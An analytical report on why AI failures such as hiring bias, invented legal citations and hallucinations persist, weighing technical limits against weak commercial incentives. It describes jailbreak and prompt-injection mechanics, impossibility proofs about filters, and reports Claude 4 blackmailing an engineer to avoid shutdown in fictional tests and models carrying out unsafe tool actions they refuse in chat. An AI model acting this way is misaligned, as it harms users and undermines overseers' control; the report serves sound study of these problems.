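Audits of language models in hiring have produced conflicting results about which groups the models favour. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) matched CVs to job descriptions in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, varying only the applicants' names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests, and women's names in only 11%. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the opposite in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave leading chatbots of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, realistic details about the employer. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

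Both results may be right, because the two teams tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan used models that score how closely two texts match, which usually lack a chatbot's safety training. Chatbot developers train against prejudice and may have overcorrected, as Google did in 2024 when Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks also found that simple instructions to avoid bias worked in simplified tests but failed when the tests included the realistic details. A company that ran only the simplified tests would have concluded that the fault was gone.

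The bias has reversed direction in these chatbots, so the original complaint, that software marks down Black applicants, would no longer hold for them. But an applicant's race or sex still changes the result, and the table defines this failure family broadly enough to include any such effect. None of the table's tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

| Case | First public report | Fix announced | Latest test | Status |
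|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" label in Google Photos | June 2015 | 2015; label removed, block later widened | May 2023; only user complaints since | Instance: blocked by a workaround. Family: unknown |
| Face analysis errors for darker-skinned women | February 2018 | 2018; new versions from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | August 2018, five companies | Instances: still found, at much lower rates in the three named products. Family: still found |
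| Violent completions about Muslims in GPT models | 2020 or earlier, by OpenAI; measured in January 2021 | 2022; retraining on human ratings | 2023, ChatGPT | Instance: still found, less often than in GPT-3. Family: still found |
| Prejudice triggered by African American English | 2024 | None known | 2026, open models and GPT-4o mini | Instances: unknown. Family: still found |
| Race and sex bias in hiring | 2024 or earlier | None known | 2025, leading chatbots of the time | Instances: unknown. Family: still found, with the direction reversed |

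## How long fabricated facts and citations have lasted

A single lookup can expose a citation to an invented court case, while bias usually becomes visible only across many outputs. Such citations are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They are the best-documented kind because judges and opposing lawyers have reason to check them, and courts publish what they find.

### From one airline case to 2,334 decisions

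In 2023 two lawyers used ChatGPT to research *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Six weeks before this now-famous ruling, a court in Western Australia had dismissed the appeal of a man who cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with ChatGPT's help.

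Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and it leaves out most cases where this was only alleged. The total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

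This fifteenfold rise could have happened without models becoming less accurate, because the count also depends on how many people draft filings with AI, how many citations the model supplies, how many users fail to check them, and how often a court notices a fabricated one and writes about it. If three times as many people use AI and the error rate halves, the count still goes up by half, and use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

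The role of better detection is harder to judge. eDiscovery Today doubted that it explains the growth, since better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. But a judge who couldn't find a cited case in 2023 may not have suspected AI or mentioned the problem in the ruling, and no later search would find that lawsuit.

The number of cases has recently started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

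However, part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, and the last two weeks of that month can hardly account for the other 254. Charlotin must have found many of them months later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate tally of confirmed and suspected cases was still rising quickly, from 76 on 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

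### How often models invent a legal citation

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested the models themselves, using eight that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They took real filings that contained invented citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases and counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference.

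The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, concludes that hallucination rates in free systems have stagnated. That may be too pessimistic for late 2026, since GPT-5.1 is now about a year old.

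Even a low rate of fabrication per citation puts a fake in many documents. If a brief has ten citations, each with the same independent chance of being fake, the chance of at least one fake is 94% at GPT-3.5's rate, 12% at GPT-4o's and 49% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the chance further. They cite less famous cases too, so a reader is less likely to recognise a fake. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o.

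These rates leave out real cases that a model misquotes or misdescribes. Such errors may be replacing citations of cases that don't exist. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US federal appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law.

### Invented academic references

Researchers noticed the same fault in academic references in 2023. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports these figures and tested ten newer models, most of them small and cheap, without web search.

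| Developer | Older model | Invented references | Newer model | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | GPT-5 mini | 11.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% |

These two newer models had the lowest and highest rates of the ten. GPT-5 mini improved partly by citing less. It gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o mini, with about a quarter fewer real ones and almost nine-tenths fewer invented ones (406, compared with 3,542). All the rates are probably somewhat too high, because when Naser had another model search for 75 of the references marked as invented, it found eight were real.

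Other tests give even wider ranges. In *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, 14% to 95% of references were invalid, depending on the model. The topics and models differ too much from those tested in 2023 to show an industry-wide trend, but some models on sale in 2026 do no better than GPT-3.5 did.

Counts of fake references in published papers have the same weakness as Charlotin's count of court cases. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. An audit described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found invented references in 0.28% of papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. Most of that rise must come from more authors using models and not checking the results, since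 models didn't become nine times less accurate in a year.

### The reversal of April 2025

Newer models can also get facts wrong more often than older ones. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI published results for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, on PersonQA, a test that asks for publicly available facts about people. Without web search, o3 answered 33% of the questions wrong and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1.

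OpenAI's system card for the two models attributes o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge. It says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones. The published figures support this. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| Model, without search | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong share of answers given |
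|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Right answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers by 17, so more than half of the extra answers were wrong. A company that looked only at the share of right answers would have seen an improvement. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

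Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported PersonQA error rates of 2.4% for o3 and 4.3% for the new ChatGPT agent, when both could search the web. OpenAI then turned to other hallucination tests, such as SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions used in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The PersonQA figures therefore can't be tracked through to the models of 2026.

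### Knowing more or guessing less

SimpleQA results show that error rates can fall even when models answer no more questions correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Most tests rank models by correct answers alone, which rewards guessing.

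The larger models changed less. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists wrong-answer rates of 52% for GPT-4o, 46% for o3 and 40% for GPT-5-thinking, a modest fall of 12 points. The questions are hard, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Models from mid-2026 still differ widely in how readily they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figure was 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages leave out the questions a model answered correctly, so a model that knows a lot can guess every time and still be wrong less often overall than a cautious one that knows little.

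### What search added

The same model's results with and without search show how much the tool contributes. For o3 on PersonQA, search cut wrong answers from 33% to 2.4%, with no change of model. OpenAI also published results for GPT-5 on FActScore, which measures the share of false claims in longer answers. OpenAI's chart without browsing and its chart with browsing appear to give these rates:

| Model | False claims without search | False claims with search |
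|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search cut the rate of false claims by about three-quarters for both models. GPT-5-thinking's rate was more than four-fifths lower than the older model's, with or without search. The two improvements were therefore largely independent, and together they reduced false claims about 24-fold between models released four months apart. A model can leave uncertain claims out of a longer answer, which may be why GPT-5-thinking improved so much here and so little on SimpleQA.

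Progress after that was uneven. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports that OpenAI's own tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations found false claims at 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-4o on legal citations.

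Search helps less with citations than with simple facts. *GhostCite* found that search had no consistent effect on invented references, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that models with web access still produce them. Specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before they answer, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. With a search tool, 27 scored higher and six scored lower. The scores are for legal reasoning, so they measure invented citations only indirectly.

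Search products can also produce fabricated citations. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that 45% of the news answers they had collected from AI assistants had at least one significant problem. That figure is much higher than the hallucination rates above, partly because it includes poor sourcing as well as false statements.

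A model with a search tool may not look up every citation it writes, but models are good at catching fake citations when checking is their whole task. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to the web and a free case database. It caught every citation to a non-existent case but missed about half of the wrong page numbers. It also raised many false alarms, partly because the database is incomplete. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, and it flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from the database. A chatbot that checked its own citations this way would stop most invented cases, but it would be slower and would reject some real ones.

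| Case | First public report | Fix announced | Latest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citations | May 2023 (suspected); *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | None known for the family | GPT-5.1, published June 2026 | Instances: unknown. Family: still found, at lower rates |
| Invented academic references | 2023 | None known for the family | March 2026, ten mostly small models | Instances: unknown. Family: still found |
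| Wrong answers about people (PersonQA) from o3 | April 2025 | None known for the model itself; search added as a tool | July 2025, o3 with search | Instances: unknown. Family: still found, at a much lower rate with search |
| False claims in longer answers from OpenAI's models | 2025 or earlier | August 2025; GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, on a different test from the one used for o3 | Instances: unknown. Family: still found, at about 1% of claims |

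ChatGPT's default model invented about 25% of its legal citations in 2023, 1.2% in 2024 and 6.6% in late 2025. Without search, the two models tested in 2023 invented 18% and 55% of their academic references, and the ten tested in 2026 invented between 11% and 57%. With search, OpenAI's better models make false claims about 1% of the time in longer answers.

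## The case that no known method removes these failures

Developers have made many of these failures rarer but have seldom eliminated a whole kind. The simplest explanation is that nobody knows how. A programmer can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by finding the lines of code responsible and changing them. In a language model, the cause of a fault such as inventing court cases is spread across many of the model's billions of weights. A developer can train the model on better examples until the fault becomes rare, but can't find the cause and delete it.

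On this view, even a careful, well-funded company with good bug reports from users would keep finding new instances of old failures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a strong version of this view for jailbreaks, prompt injection and several other attacks, and warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, so some people inside AI companies share this pessimism.

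### A decade of adversarial examples

The argument starts from an older problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. For example, changes too small to notice can make software label a photo of a cat as guacamole. Researchers made the problem as simple as they could. In a typical version, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the label is wrong. Programs can search for the most damaging changes automatically, and developers can train models on the results. Some defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the label.

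After a decade of work, even this simplified problem is largely unsolved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that machines are far less robust to attack than people, and that an attacker can often reduce software to random guessing even on tasks where it is normally more accurate than humans.

Rando and colleagues argue that chatbots are harder to protect in almost every respect. Harmful answers have no exact definition, so testers often use another model to judge them. Attackers can type anything, so developers can't define a limited set of inputs and prove the model safe on it. Automated searches for attacks work poorly on text, and human experts still found the strongest attacks when the paper came out. Developers therefore couldn't generate those attacks in bulk and train against them.

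Jailbreaks might be easier to stop than adversarial images in one respect. An image classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for building explosives. Some researchers have looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that precede such answers and could be used to block them. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that similar detectors for adversarial images eventually failed against new attacks.

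A problem that has gone unsolved for a decade is hard, but it may still have a solution. The paper's claim that worst-case security has "barely improved" also looks too strong for some current products, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the leading Claude and GPT models. However, FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and a determined attacker would adapt to the defence.

### Lessons that don't carry over

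Safety training can cover only a sample of the situations a model will meet. It works in the rest only if the model generalises, meaning that it applies what it learned to new cases. The bias tests showed a simple failure to generalise, in which OpenAI's training made a model careful with the word "Muslim" but much less careful with typical Muslim names.

Anthropic found a larger gap in its training when its models began to act as agents, using software tools. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools. In fictional tests where the model could act by itself, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this gap was largely responsible, and that the model fell back on patterns from its main training run, including science fiction about AI.

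Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations like those in the test only cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of tests, so a company that looked only at the original test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

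Two studies from October 2026 found the same gap between words and actions in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five models handled 2,304 prompts in chat and with tools. Models used tools to carry out unsafe requests that they refused in chat, in some cases up to 66% of them. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain the failures. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models don't always refuse the same requests when controlling a robot, though that study was small and used only one wording for each task.

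Training on more tasks may not be enough to remove these failures. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The models copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but copied the safe one much less accurately on new tasks. This happened with a simulated drone and with a small language model that handled customer records.

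For example, if a drone's destination moves by a metre, the shortest route hardly changes, but a route that has to avoid a danger zone may switch to the other side of it. Safe behaviour can therefore differ sharply between similar tasks, which makes it harder to infer from examples. Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of control systems that must withstand disturbances. Under certain conditions, requiring safety can make the best controller change far more sharply from task to task, with no upper limit on how much more. These systems are much simpler than a commercial chatbot, but the experiments suggest the same pattern.

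Other results are more hopeful. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Although these conversations hardly resembled the test, they improved the result as much as a set of closely matching examples 28 times larger. They also improved results in the broader tests. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made the model harder to steer towards harm.

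The companies have reported conflicting results from training a model on documents that portray AI behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training improved behaviour in tests very unlike the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect faded as the tests became less like the training documents, and that the training made no difference when the model acted as an agent. Safety training sometimes generalises well, but developers can't yet predict when it will, so they have to test each new setting. They tend to learn about the settings they missed when the model fails in them.

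### Refusals that depend on the first words

Safety training can also affect mainly the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

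A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the test instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with the first few words of a refusal, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. A model can thus look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal. The team then compared the versions with and without safety training token by token and found that they differed mostly at the beginning of the reply. If a reply got past its opening without a refusal, the training did little to prevent harmful content in the rest.

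This happens because of how developers train models. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then change their minds, so the examples never show the model how to recover from a harmful opening. When developers score the model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow one.

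This weakness seems at least partly repairable. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more resistant to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still registers harmful content deep into a reply, so a developer could use that signal to stop the reply.

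However, Peter Henderson, one of the paper's authors, calls deeper training "a careful balancing act" because tighter constraints make a chatbot less useful (O'Regan, 2025, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*). His co-author Prateek Mittal says that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient. Shallowness is therefore better evidence that the usual methods were crude than that no method can work.

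### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection comes closer to being a flaw in the design itself. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost 30 years old. An attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as a name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

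David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why the remedy for SQL injection isn't available for language models. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, nothing in the model's design marks it as data. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to take account of the label, but it learns only a tendency to do so, which can fail. Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can always rephrase them. He concludes that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection was.

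This judgement is about current language models and doesn't rule out a different design that keeps the two apart. It also applies only to the model. David C recommends limiting what the whole system can do, using ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model. For example, an assistant that reads email from strangers should have no access to tools that the company wouldn't let those strangers use. An attack might still work on the model, but it would do little damage. But people want assistants to read their email and act on it, and this rule forbids much of that.

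The history of SQL injection also weakens the idea that technical difficulty explains everything, since it suggests that a fault can last for many years even when a complete fix exists. Hackers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer default settings.

### Why models keep guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gives the most developed argument about invented facts. It explains why the main training run produces false statements and why later training fails to remove them.

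A model that always answers would make errors even if its training text contained none. A famous person's birthday appears in the text many times, and the model learns it. Other birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. It has to guess these, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

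The model will therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, about one percentage point with a billion training examples. It also assumes the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. The main training run tends to produce calibrated models.

Kalai and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one because it requires avoiding every false alternative.

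After the main training run, developers could train the model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If the model is 10% confident, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If each wrong answer instead lost 3 points, a guess made with confidence *p* would earn *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, so guessing would beat abstaining only if *p* were above 75%.

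| Confidence in the answer | Average score for guessing, no penalty | Average score for guessing, penalty of 3 | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 |

A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above confidence *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question so that a model can adjust to it. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

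Adding one more test for hallucination won't change much while other tests reward guessing. A company can remove a verbal tic, such as opening every reply with "Certainly", by testing for it, because none of the model's other scores depend on it, but a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every popular test. Giving the model search doesn't remove the problem either, because guessing still earns a higher score whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

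Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A language model can do this to some extent, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did when it declined to answer about half of the questions on a hard test. The 20% in the example limits what a model can know, but the model doesn't have to answer every question. The second half of the argument is therefore about incentives. Developers know how to make models guess less, but the usual tests penalise models that do.

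### Two proofs about limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that safety methods must leave gaps. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to any piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof needs four assumptions:

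- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- The bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. Sentences typical of the bad part are more probable under it than under the good part, by an average factor of at least about e^β each, however long the text gets.
- The model's weights are fixed, and nothing intervenes in its workings while it runs.

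Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, some prompt will bring the model's average score down to γ + ε or lower. The prompt needs no more than (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences. It works because a prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds that the text comes from that part by about e^β, while safety training only lowers the starting odds.

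This result is worrying because the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated from Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With log 1/α at 18, β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.2 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer raises this only to 2.9, so training that looks like a huge improvement in ordinary use would barely slow an attacker down.

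How far the theorem applies to real products depends on its assumptions. Nobody can separate a real model into its good and bad parts, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. They tested attitudes such as disagreeableness, which are very different from weapons advice. Training a model to recover after a bad start may break the third assumption, because the good part would then also contain text that begins badly. The theorem also doesn't cover separate filters.

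*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption, under which a message can stay unreadable to anyone who uses less than a set amount of computation. The model has enough computation to read such a message, but the filter doesn't. Making the filter as powerful as the model doesn't solve the problem alone, because the company would then have to make the filter safe too.

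Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a flaw once regarded as theoretical let thieves take more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to trust filters completely, but it doesn't show that the filters on today's chatbots are weak. A company can also inspect its own model's internal activity, which the filter in the theorem cannot do.

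Neither proof measures how well a real system could do. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes closer by deriving the best result any training method could achieve for a given starting model and scoring system. Comparing real models with that limit would show whether developers have nearly exhausted their methods or are using them badly.

### Rare failures and cheap attacks

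The main objection to all such limits is that the proofs show only that a failure can happen, not how often it will happen or how hard it would be to cause. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this point about an earlier proof that every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. An infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that fails on exactly one input of each length above a thousand characters has infinitely many failures, but users would almost never encounter one.

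Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the method. But they assume nothing about patterns in language, so their proof could require far more data than any company can collect. The proof also doesn't cover cases in which the training text doesn't match the questions users ask.

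The objection works well for failures that users run into by accident. If invented citations became a thousand times rarer, lawyers would see a thousand times fewer of them, and the remaining ones would hardly matter. The same is true of biased outputs.

It works less well against attackers, who choose their inputs. A prompt that nobody would type by chance is just as dangerous to a company if someone can find it deliberately. Rando and colleagues distinguish between average and worst-case safety for this reason. It is also why the logarithm in Wolf and colleagues' formula matters, since under their assumptions rarity gives little protection. Security against jailbreaks and prompt injection depends on how much effort it takes to find an attack, and none of these proofs limits how far a developer can raise that effort. FAR.AI's results for Grok and Claude show that it can differ greatly between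 products on sale in the same month.

Technical difficulty therefore explains well why whole families of attacks survive. It explains invented facts less well, because developers can already reduce errors by having models answer fewer questions. It explains individual instances poorly. Blocking one known prompt requires no new theory of machine learning, yet the Inception jailbreak apparently still worked on Claude, in the same wording, about 19 months after publication.

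## The case that companies gain too little from fixing them

Blocking a known prompt takes little effort, so a company that leaves one working for 19 months may have little to gain from blocking it. On this view, many old failures last because they cost developers less than repairs would. Much of the harm falls on people other than the developer, buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and some faults please paying users. Rivals also release new models quickly, so a company that delays for repairs can lose sales.

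### Who bears the cost

This argument predates chatbots. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reviewed research on why computer systems stay insecure and reported that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

One of their examples is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal, unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with claiming that their machines were secure, so the customer had to be mistaken or lying. Although this arrangement seems to have favored the British banks, they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and became careless. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for the damage.

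An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Air pollution is the usual example, and Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to it. In 2000, a computer owner might have paid $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk. But a typical virus of the time used infected computers to attack a website such as Microsoft's, and few owners would have paid to protect Microsoft.

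Many AI failures harm people other than the company that developed the model. A job applicant marked down by a biased model is usually not the developer's customer. When a lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented, the judge and opposing lawyers lose time checking it, and in *Mata v. Avianca* the court fined the lawyers and their firm, not OpenAI. The victim of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken chatbot may never have used one.

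Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a year, and the developer bears 5% of that, or $500,000. A fix that costs $2 million and removes the fault for a year would leave society $8 million better off but the developer $1.5 million worse off. A developer that cared only about money would not fix the fault. Lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity can change its decision by increasing its share of the cost of the harm.

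### What buyers can't see

Customers could still reward safer products if they could recognise them. Anderson and Moore explain why they often can't, using the economist George Akerlof's model of the used car market. A town has 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average value, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that. The price soon falls to about $1,000, and only lemons are for sale.

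Software buyers can't check a vendor's claims about security either, so they won't pay extra for security, and the vendor has little reason to invest in it. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure its own product is.

The problem is probably worse with chatbots because their faults appear only some of the time. A customer who tries a chatbot for an afternoon can't tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one. Published test scores help less than they could because most tests reward guessing.

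Publicity can partly solve this problem. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Arora and colleagues, which found that vendors fixed security flaws faster after public disclosure, although attacks also increased. Companies named in the first facial-analysis audit likewise cut their error rates within months.

### The cost of moving first

Companies also gain from releasing products early. Anderson and Moore call "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many software markets, because customers reward new features and being first. The pressure to release early is strongest for products such as operating systems, which become more valuable as more people use them. A company trying to dominate such a market also needs outside developers to write programs for its system, and strict security makes their work harder. Switching chatbots is probably easier than switching operating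 systems, so AI companies should be under more pressure than operating system makers to fix faults that users notice.

A recent settlement over social media shows how much a company can worry about acting alone. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia that its apps harmed teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and access at night, but will tighten these limits only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent obligations. About $5 billion of the possible $17.1 billion in payments depends on the same condition. The condition can lapse if a similar new app attracts at least five million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months.

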